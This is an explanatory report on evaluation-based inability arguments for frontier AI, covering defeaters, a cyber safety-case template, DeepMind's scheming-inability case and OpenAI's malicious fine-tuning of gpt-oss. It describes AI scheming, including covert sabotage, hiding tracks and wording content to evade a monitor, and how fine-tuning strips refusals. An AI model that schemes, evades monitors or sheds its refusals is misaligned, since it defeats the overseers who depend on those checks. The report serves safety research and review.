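# Defeaters raised against evaluation-based inability arguments for frontier AI models

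## What an inability argument claims and what counts as a defeater

An inability argument is a way of justifying the release of an AI model. The developer tests the model on tasks related to some serious harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and finds that it does badly. The developer concludes that the model could neither cause the harm nor help a person cause it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in that reasoning.

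According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, relied mainly on inability arguments in 2024. They did not always write these arguments out. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe implicitly makes an inability argument.

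### Safety cases and the place of inability

An inability argument is normally part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the standard engineering definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and engineers now also write safety cases for aircraft, railways, cars, medical systems and other technologies. The operating environment matters for AI because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers if something goes wrong, but cannot do so once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The same model may therefore need a different safety case if its weights are published.

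In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer might use in a safety case into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. A trustworthiness argument is that the system reliably behaves as intended, even though it could do great harm. A deference argument is that another AI system, credible enough to act as an adviser, judges the system to be safe. Clymer and colleagues compare these, in that order, to reasons to expect that a robber will not steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, the robber is in jail, the robber does not steal, or the head of security vouches for the diamond's safety.

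They expect developers to move through the four in that order as models improve, because an inability argument stops working once the model gains the capability it was said to lack. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same forecast.

The boundary between inability and control also affects how testers should work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is a safeguard, so a low score that comes from refusals is evidence for control, not inability.

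### From threat model to conclusion

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, set out a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer first lists threat models, each of which describes a route to harm by naming who acts, by what means and against what target. The developer then tests the AI model on at least the easiest of these, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, on the reasoning that a model too weak for them is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

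Testing a real attack would be dangerous, so the developer next chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the real activity. The developer then sets a threshold, the score below which the model counts as unable to cause the harm. The threshold is usually based on a human baseline, the score that people of a known skill level reach on the same tasks. Testers then run the tasks with full elicitation, which means they try to get the model's best performance by refining prompts, adding tools and training the model further on similar tasks. If the score stays below the threshold for every threat model, the developer concludes that the model is unable to cause the harm.

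In an invented example of this chain, a developer worries that a person with no technical training could use its new model to break into the control system of a water plant. Testers pick 40 hacking puzzles, each with a string of characters hidden in a vulnerable practice computer. Novices with only a search engine solve 5 of the 40 on average, and trainee security staff solve 18. The developer sets the threshold at 18 because it fears the model could lift a novice to a trainee's level. After weeks of elicitation, the model solves 9. The developer concludes that the model cannot give a novice a trainee's skills and, after similar results for the other threat models, that releasing it poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

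Each step in this chain follows from the result below it only if a further assumption holds. Safety engineers write that assumption down as a side-claim. The example needs at least the following side-claims.

| Step | Side-claim |
|---|---|
| From overall cyber risk to the water plant and the other listed threat models | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm |
| From the water plant to the 40 puzzles | A model that fails the puzzles would also be of no real help against a plant |
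| From the puzzles to a threshold of 18 | A model that scores below the trainees cannot lift a novice to their level |
| From the threshold to the measured score of 9 | The testers got the model's best performance |
| From the score on test day to safety after release | Better tools or further training by users will not carry the model past 18 |

The last row comes from Clymer and colleagues, who include a separate premise that the system stays incapable for as long as it is in use.

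### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

One success is enough to prove that the model can break into the practice computers, but a failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the prompt, tool or training that would bring the skill out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests establish a lower bound on ability, since the model can do at least what it did, but cannot establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's limit.

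Their main illustration is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that provides a model with tools, memory and a loop for working in several steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

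A little arithmetic makes the asymmetry exact. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for a stricter way of writing safety cases, recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they cite, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(E given C) − P(E given not-C)) / (P(E given C) + P(E given not-C)),

where E is the evidence and C the claim. The value is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for evidence that could as easily have turned up if the claim were false. Suppose that a model without the skill fails a test 98 times in 100, and that a model with the skill, tested carelessly, still fails 50 times in 100. A pass then weighs (0.50 − 0.02) / (0.50 + 0.02), or about 0.92, as evidence of ability. A failure weighs (0.98 − 0.50) / (0.98 + 0.50), or about 0.32, as evidence of inability. If better elicitation cuts the skilled model's failures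 to 5 in 100, the weight of a failure rises to 0.90. These figures are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against attaching numbers at all. The difficulty for a real developer is that the whole result turns on how often a skilled model would fail this particular test, which is the quantity nobody can observe directly.

How much undiscovered abilities weaken an inability argument depends on who might cause the harm. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need to match only what human attackers could draw out of the model, which may be much less than its full potential. Even so, they think it extremely likely that current tests miss important threat models or leave abilities undiscovered, and they note that attackers are in almost as good a position as testers once the weights are public. A model that acted on its own, against its developer's wishes, might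 use abilities that no tester had found.

Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard a model's failure after supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples of the task) as strong evidence of inability. They also recommend a margin of safety. The developer should show that the model fails much easier versions of the task too, so that ordinary improvements after release would not make it dangerous. They rate dangerous-capability tests as potentially strong evidence when this margin is large. The disagreement is then about whether the margin exceeds any improvement attackers could achieve. In the invented example it probably does not, since a far smaller improvement than GPT-4 Turbo's would raise the model from 9 to above 18. The AI Security Institute likewise says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold.

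Occasionally a model's inability follows from its design, so the developer does not need to test for it. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model built to handle text, cannot process audio. Developers cannot rule out hacking skill this way.

### What counts as a defeater

Safety engineers took the idea of a defeater from informal logic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which Goemans and colleagues drew on, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, which may still be true.

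If an outside researcher showed that novices using the invented model solved 25 of the 40 puzzles, that would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim that the model cannot raise a novice to a trainee's level. If a reviewer pointed out that all 40 puzzles involve ordinary web servers, while a water plant runs on industrial controllers, that would be an undercutting defeater. The model might still be useless against a plant, but the developer would have no good grounds for saying so.

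*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, undermining defeaters, for attacks on the quality of the evidence itself. An example would be the discovery that the practice computers crashed during 12 of the 40 runs. Bloomfield and Rushby count such cases as undercutting. For most purposes, what matters is whether a reviewer has shown that the claim is wrong or that the developer failed to establish it. Inability arguments are especially open to the second objection, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability.

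Reviewers deliberately look for defeaters because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) raise this concern in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, on the grounds that human judgement is fallible and tends towards confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues suggest a courtroom-like arrangement in which the developer argues for safety as strongly as it can, and other people, first inside the company and then outside it, are assigned to find the flaws.

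### How an open doubt spreads upward

In the Assurance 2.0 method, a developer should make each step deductive wherever possible, so that the supporting claims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. Losing any one of them therefore breaks the step. Barrett and colleagues, who applied the method to the cyber template, explain that until someone settles whether a defeater is sound, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, up to the claim that deployment is safe. The case is complete only when the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, which is a doubt the team could not remove and whose risk someone has assessed and judged acceptable.

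The objection about industrial controllers undercuts the side-claim that a model that fails the puzzles would be no help in attacking a water plant. This leaves the claim about the water plant unsupported, and with it the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The objection does not affect the score of 9 out of 40 or the developer's claims about other threat models. The unsupported claims may still be true, since the model may well be harmless.

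The rule is strict, since a small unresolved doubt has the same formal effect as a serious one. Estimating how much each doubt should reduce confidence is a separate step in the method. Assurance 2.0 is also not the profession's common standard. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, at most two of whom named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

### Four ways to answer a defeater

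If the developer can prove from the logs that the 12 crashes affected only the score display and that the model's runs finished normally, this refutes the doubt and the argument stays as it was.

If the doubt is fair, the developer can add the missing evidence. For the water plant, this could mean building 15 more puzzles around industrial controllers, having novices and trainees attempt them, and testing the model again. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as strengthening the side-claim and its support. If the model does well on the new puzzles, however, the developer has found a rebutting defeater.

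The developer can also narrow the claim to what the existing evidence supports. The 40 web-server puzzles might support the claim that the model gives novices no serious help in attacking ordinary websites. Barrett and colleagues describe a related option, in which the developer claims only that the probability of harm above a stated size is below some figure, and can be more confident in that weaker claim. A claim limited to websites no longer supports a conclusion about all cyber risk, so the developer must cover water plants with another argument.

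The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Suppose testers cannot rule out that users will build much better scaffolding within a year. The developer could estimate how likely that is and how much harm would follow, and then openly decide to release the model anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it decisive that the developer knows about the doubt, has examined it and has made a conscious decision. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes documenting such doubts, with a written rationale whenever someone dismisses one, so that reviewers can audit the reasoning.

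Acceptance is also the easiest of the four to abuse. Barrett and colleagues note that residual doubts are supposed to be minor, but many of the defeaters in the cyber template look significant. They also found that Assurance 2.0 has no procedure for assessing the risk, and that a convincing assessment may be impossible when the doubt concerns kinds of attack nobody has seen yet.

Bloomfield and Rushby also allow a developer to respond to a defeater by changing the system itself. For an inability argument, this usually leaves the objection unanswered. If a developer responds to the water-plant objection by adding a filter that blocks questions about industrial controllers, the model may well be safer, but the case for releasing it now depends on the filter and is therefore a control argument.

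## Three published inability arguments and their reviewers

This section covers three published inability arguments, whose steps outsiders can examine. In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute published a template inability argument for cyberattacks, which does not address a particular model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Later that year OpenAI argued that gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was publishing, would stay below a danger threshold even if an attacker trained it further.

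### The cyber template

Goemans and colleagues offer their template as a proof of concept. They set out what a developer would have to claim to justify deploying a model, and what evidence each claim would need. They report no test results.

The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if its developer deploys it. The paper keeps this claim qualitative, arguing that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI and that tying test scores to a number would suggest a rigour the method lacks. It also assumes that someone outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. A full safety case would need parallel arguments about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control over the model.

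Two kinds of step connect the top claim to the evidence. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, with the side-claim that they cover all of it. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with one about something testers can measure, with the side-claim that the measurement is representative. In the water-plant example, listing the threat models was a decomposition, and using 40 puzzles in place of a plant was a substitution.

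The template first separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones, which are AI-enabled attacks unlike any known attack. Developers can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they may be unable to foresee novel ones. For novel attacks, the developer instead provides evidence that it monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and can quickly take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the safety case is not strictly an inability argument, because it depends on what the developer can do after release, and the developer can do little once the weights are public.

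The branch for conventional attacks links threat models to test results. The attackers in these threat models range from novices to well-funded states, and their methods include malware and targeted phishing emails. Goemans and colleagues develop one threat model in full, in which a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

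Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles like those in the water-plant example, stand in for the attack. One set tests whether the model can find vulnerabilities, for instance by naming the file that contains a flaw, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. Each set has thresholds that correspond to the scores of attackers at different skill levels.

The developer then chooses one or more ways of running the challenges. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt them while chatting with the model. In an automated evaluation, the model works through them as an agent, either alone or with some hints or oversight from a tester. Goemans and colleagues consider automated tests important because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting. The argument ultimately rests on the results and on evidence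 that the tests contained no material errors and that the testers drew out the model's abilities.

Goemans and colleagues themselves raise eight defeaters against this structure. Two concern monitoring and withdrawing a model after release, one concerns the list of threat models, two concern the tasks and thresholds, and three concern elicitation. They suggest answers to some, and say that a comprehensive safety case should state how the developer deals with each.

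### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their argument in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They consider a model that works inside the company and might secretly sabotage its code, research or decisions.

A team of outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), sets out the logic in two branches, both of which concern the same pair of abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness covers a model's knowledge of what it is and how its developer is using it, its ability to use that knowledge for its own ends, and its efforts to find out more. The argument runs as follows:

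1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The premises are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, and the conclusion is ¬H, where H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is situational awareness. The argument is logically valid, so any doubt must concern a premise or the meaning of a term.

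The "or" in the second premise makes DeepMind's task easier, because it only has to show that the model lacks one of the abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that despite the test results there is a 20% chance that the model has the required stealth and a 20% chance that it has the required awareness. If the two chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if a single cause such as poor elicitation would have hidden both abilities, the chance of both could be close to 20%, and the second branch would add almost no confidence. The reviewers point out that guidance for writing safety cases discourages either-or arguments, because adequate confidence often requires both parts.

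The first premise covers stealth and situational awareness. For stealth, DeepMind reasons that oversight of human employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to match the most skilled people at escaping notice. For situational awareness, it cites expert consensus.

The second premise relies on proxy tasks. The stealth tasks include covering the tracks of a forbidden action and wording prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it, and DeepMind compares the model's results with those of people. In a typical situational-awareness task, an agent must realise that it has to change a configuration file to finish its job. DeepMind uses a minimum pass rate as the threshold for these tasks.

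*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, reports that it solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. DeepMind ran these tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines critical capability levels at which a model might need stronger protections and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. The company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical capability level in any of the framework's four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment.

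DeepMind states its conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the safety case diagram, it writes that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract of the same paper describes the model as "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly limits the claim to severe harm through scheming. In *Gemini 2.5*, the company concludes only that the model is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm, though that sentence covers all four areas of the framework.

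The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim in the diagram broad, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption makes the case a mixture of an inability argument and a control argument. An inability is supposed to hold without any safeguards, but in DeepMind's case, how much stealth would be dangerous depends on human oversight. If the company relaxed its oversight, a less stealthy model could do harm, and the same test scores would be weaker evidence of safety. On first reading, members of the review team were unsure which kind of argument it was.

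DeepMind limited the case to internal deployment and to the immediate successors of the models it had tested, within four months. It did not define severe harm in the paper, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5. DeepMind cited the case in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which suggests that it had. But in a later version of the framework, from September 2025, DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and its capability levels in that area as illustrative. Each reviewer listed the purposes DeepMind might have had in mind, and together they came up with 14, from supporting a deployment decision to setting a baseline for tracking later models.

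### OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could train the published models to ignore their safety rules, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI could hardly have justified the release with a control argument, since the attackers would control the models. It had to show that the models would be too weak to cause severe harm even in attackers' hands.

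The threshold was the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in its default form and reported that it fell below the indicative thresholds for High in all three areas. That result could not show that the model was incapable, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and an attacker could remove that safeguard. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer.

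OpenAI therefore simulated the attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. They assume this adversary could train an existing model much further but could not train a comparable one from scratch.

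OpenAI's researchers played the attacker themselves, using what they call malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser and another to solve capture-the-flag challenges. For this they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts, and the same internal software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from OpenAI's High capability threshold in that area and they thought extra training was unlikely to change this.

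OpenAI did not fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss-20b, so its conclusion about worst-case misuse applies to that model only on the assumption that it would still be the weaker of the two after the same fine-tuning.

To interpret the scores, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned models scored below o3 overall, so OpenAI inferred that they were also below High. This inference assumes that OpenAI had judged o3 correctly and that the tests rank the models in order of their real danger. In biology, the researchers also compared the models with human experts. The margin mattered most there because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

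OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say that they do not make the final determination of risk, which OpenAI reaches through a wider process that also considers threat models and available safeguards, but that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. No such link is documented for DeepMind's case, and the cyber template had no model to release.

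OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, and concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version. This argument concerns the danger a release adds, and it does not require inability. A developer could make the same argument for a dangerous model if equally dangerous ones were already public. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk, since a series of small advances could bring open models to High without any single release appearing to matter.

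OpenAI published the results, the threshold's general definition and a list of the study's limitations, but did not present them as a formal safety case. Readers have to work out which assumption each limitation affects.

### What the reviewers could see

Goemans and colleagues reported no formal review of the cyber template, but they thanked 23 people for feedback, including Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the Assurance 2.0 method, and Mary Phuong and Rohin Shah, who published DeepMind's scheming case with their colleagues six months later. The template contained no test results to check, so Barrett and colleagues could examine only its reasoning when they applied Assurance 2.0 to it in 2025.

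Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new biotechnology; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how well AI agents can hack. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and scaffolding, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers.

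METR also received transcripts of test runs. These transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model to which the researchers had applied the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account. METR could therefore influence how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but saw its results only afterwards.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that would improve the elicitation of dangerous abilities or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR says it did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's abilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than those in the threat model. The reviewers made 22 recommendations within these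 limits, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. It says this did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it removed one passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The passage concerned OpenAI's response to a request for clear criteria for High, so readers cannot follow that exchange in full.

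SecureBio had closer access to the model. It commented on the method and tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biological tasks, and its staff tried by hand to provoke dangerous answers.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case had no comparable access, but they chose their own questions. Stephen Barrett, first author of the 2025 study of the cyber template, led the work, and Bloomfield contributed to it. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from what the company had published, chiefly the paper, the Frontier Safety Framework and the model card.

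Because so much information was missing, the reviewers spent part of their time supplying it. They modelled the deployed system as eleven components. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model at the centre. The reviewers also worked out how the system could lead to harm and estimated how rigorous the case needed to be. They write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early on and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

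The reviewers held the paper to the standard they thought appropriate for a deployment decision, and set out to show that the system was not safe. They judged that the test results only weakly supported the broad claims about the model's abilities. Some of the gaps they found, such as the lack of a formal record of hazards, are more excusable if DeepMind meant the paper as exploratory research, but objections to the premises apply whatever the paper's purpose.

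Their review appeared on 27 April 2026, almost a year after DeepMind's paper and long after the four months for which DeepMind had claimed its safety case would hold. The review could improve later safety cases, but it came too late to affect any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's review came early enough to change the experiments, but it left the release decision to OpenAI.

| Argument | Harm | Model | Evidence | Reviewer | Reviewer's access |
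|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template (2024) | Cyberattacks | None | None; the template describes what a developer should supply | No formal review reported; 23 people gave feedback | No model or test results to examine |
| DeepMind's scheming case (2025) | Severe harm through covert sabotage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 stealth tasks and 11 situational-awareness tasks | Six outside reviewers, in 2026 | Published documents and a clarification of the top claim |
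| OpenAI's gpt-oss argument (2025) | Biological and cyber threats | gpt-oss-120b, before and after malicious fine-tuning | Scores compared with o3 and, in biology, with human experts | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, before release | Draft paper, unpublished details of the method and a one-hour question session; SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model |

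## Do the chosen threat models cover the ways harm could happen?

A developer who overlooks a route to harm will not test for it. Goemans and colleagues address this by listing threat models and testing the easiest ones. Google DeepMind makes no such list because it claims that every route to severe harm requires the same two abilities.

### Testing only the easiest threat models

Developers cannot test every possible cyberattack. Goemans and colleagues distinguish seven levels of attacker, which combine with only three methods of attack and two kinds of target to make 42 threat models. Each would need its own tasks and thresholds, so Goemans and colleagues let developers test the easiest threat models and infer the results for the rest.

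The shortcut works when a hard attack requires every ability an easy one does, and more. A model that lacks an ability needed for the easy attack then fails at both. The template's tasks for finding vulnerabilities come close to meeting this condition. In the simplest, the model must locate a known flaw from a brief description, and in the hardest, it must find complex new flaws that existing tools cannot find. A person who cannot do the simplest task will almost certainly fail the hardest.

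A language model does not acquire skills in the order that people do, so it may do badly at something trainees find easy and well at something experts find hard. DeepMind raises a version of this doubt about its own scheming case, noting that a model might have one superhuman ability, such as writing code that people cannot follow, and use it to do harm without alerting anyone.

Different methods of attack are not nested, so a model that fails at one may still help with another. The invented model from the water-plant example solved 9 of 40 hacking puzzles, but it might still write excellent emails posing as the plant's pump supplier, which a novice could use to get a password from an engineer. That attack needs almost none of the skills the puzzles measure, so the low score is no evidence that the model couldn't help with it. Goemans and colleagues refer to the easiest threat models in the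 plural, and a developer could reasonably take this to mean the easiest for each method. That would fix the problem for every method on the developer's list.

The shortcut also assumes that a model would help weak attackers first. Suppose the model examines the plant's software and reports 200 possible flaws, of which 3 are real. A novice could not tell which 3, but a professional with five years' experience could check all 200 in a fortnight and would have gained a great deal. A developer who tested only novices would find no uplift. To detect the professional's gain, the developer would need a separate threat model for skilled attackers, even though their attack is not the easiest.

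### Harm from scale

The template defines uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled one. This leaves out attackers who do more damage at the same skill level by attacking more often. Suppose a person can send fraudulent emails to 50 small firms a month and 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, for an expected 0.5 break-ins a month. If a model automates the work and the person can reach 5,000 firms a month, the expected number rises to 50 at the same success rate. The model's score on a set of hacking puzzles would not reflect this increase.

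Goemans and colleagues define their attackers by money and time as well as skill. The three weakest can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks. A moderately resourced state spends $1 million to $10 million and several months on an operation, and employs many specialists. A model that supplied cheap labour could close part of the gap between the weaker attackers and the state without teaching them new skills.

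They acknowledge the problem. Their questions for further research include how to account for larger or more frequent attacks and how to treat AI systems that attack on their own instead of helping a person, but they offer no test for either. A developer could set a threshold on the cost of each successful attack, which would at least reflect the change from 0.5 break-ins to 50. The developer would also have to add up the results across threat models, since many small risks could be acceptable individually but not together.

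### Attack methods that nobody has disclosed

Goemans and colleagues' first doubt about the list itself is that governments may keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons. A developer cannot write a threat model for a technique it doesn't know about. They suggest that developers mitigate this by working with government, in particular the national cybersecurity authority.

An agency that knows of a secret technique might test the model against it and tell the developer only whether the model passed. The developer could then cite the result in its safety case, but outside reviewers would have to take it on trust. The agency would still not know about methods that only foreign states or criminal groups have discovered.

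Secret methods also expose a gap in how the template divides up cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence that conventional and novel attacks together cover every case, because they treat the two as opposites. But they define conventional attacks as using well-understood, currently observed techniques, and novel attacks as future ones that use speculative AI capabilities in unknown ways. A technique that a foreign intelligence service already uses in secret, without AI, fits neither definition. Defining novel attacks as any that are not conventional would close the gap, but monitoring would then have to catch secret techniques as well.

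### Novel attacks and the limits of monitoring

The template relies on monitoring instead of tests to cover novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch how people use the model, follow new research on cyberattacks, and join industry groups that share information about threats. They note that, as of 2024, no release of a language model had led to a novel attack. That record is limited evidence about a new model, which may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

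They raise two doubts about this part of the argument. One is that a novel attack could do its damage before anyone notices and responds. Monitoring prevents serious harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to withdraw the model < time for the attack to do serious harm.

The template doesn't estimate these times. If the developer has published the model's weights, the time to withdraw is effectively infinite, so the condition can never hold. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight in its threat modelling, but developers lack that foresight for novel attacks.

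In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers make the related criticism that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. A monitoring plan and an emergency protocol would show that the developer has prepared a response, but an argument would still have to explain why that response would be fast enough.

The other doubt is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market. Goemans and colleagues say only that a full safety case should state how the developer deals with each of the two doubts. The emergency protocol shows that the developer could take the model offline, but not that it would. A better answer would be to publish a list of events that trigger withdrawal and give someone outside the product team the power to order it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming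 Inability Safety Case* makes a similar criticism of DeepMind, which acknowledged the economic pressure to weaken oversight but described no governance structure, such as one with veto authority, that would resist it.

### DeepMind's premise about stealth and awareness

DeepMind's approach has an advantage over a list of threat models because it could cover routes to harm that nobody has thought of. If severe harm required both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, a model that lacked either could not cause it by any route. The argument therefore depends on the premise that both abilities are necessary.

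*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* calls this kind of argument indirect, because the developer tests for the ingredients of a harmful act rather than the act itself. The paper considers it weaker than a direct argument because it also assumes that the listed ingredients cover every way the model might succeed. Strength in one ingredient can also make up for weakness in another, so a model that understands people very well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The paper's three ingredients for manipulation are situational awareness, strategic planning and an understanding of other people's mental states, and only the first is also on DeepMind's list.

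DeepMind's case for the stealth requirement depends on a comparison with employees. One of its supporting claims reads "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labels the evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that asserts the comparison. They identified three assumptions behind it:

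- ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders;
- companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees;
- AI agents are similar enough to employees for the comparison to hold.

DeepMind's own list of defeaters counts against the last two assumptions. AI agents may work faster than people can review, and may have more opportunities to do harm. Companies may also trust them more than they trust people, or check them less to save money. The reviewers used historical cases to argue against the first assumption.

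### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. Communications of the ACM reports that the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. When the software tried to read the extra field, it read outside its allotted memory and crashed the computer.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. The true number is probably higher, since Microsoft based the estimate on crash reports that customers chose to share, as ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* explains.

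The reviewers' other main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody needed to hide anything in either case. The reviewers conclude that the important factors were access to a privileged channel, such as a software update, and the failure of ordinary controls.

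Whether these cases count as severe harm depends on the definition. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's reaches it on any of the available estimates. The reviewers put the CrowdStrike cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives a possible cost of up to £2.3 billion, not a measured loss. ITPro gives $5.4 billion.

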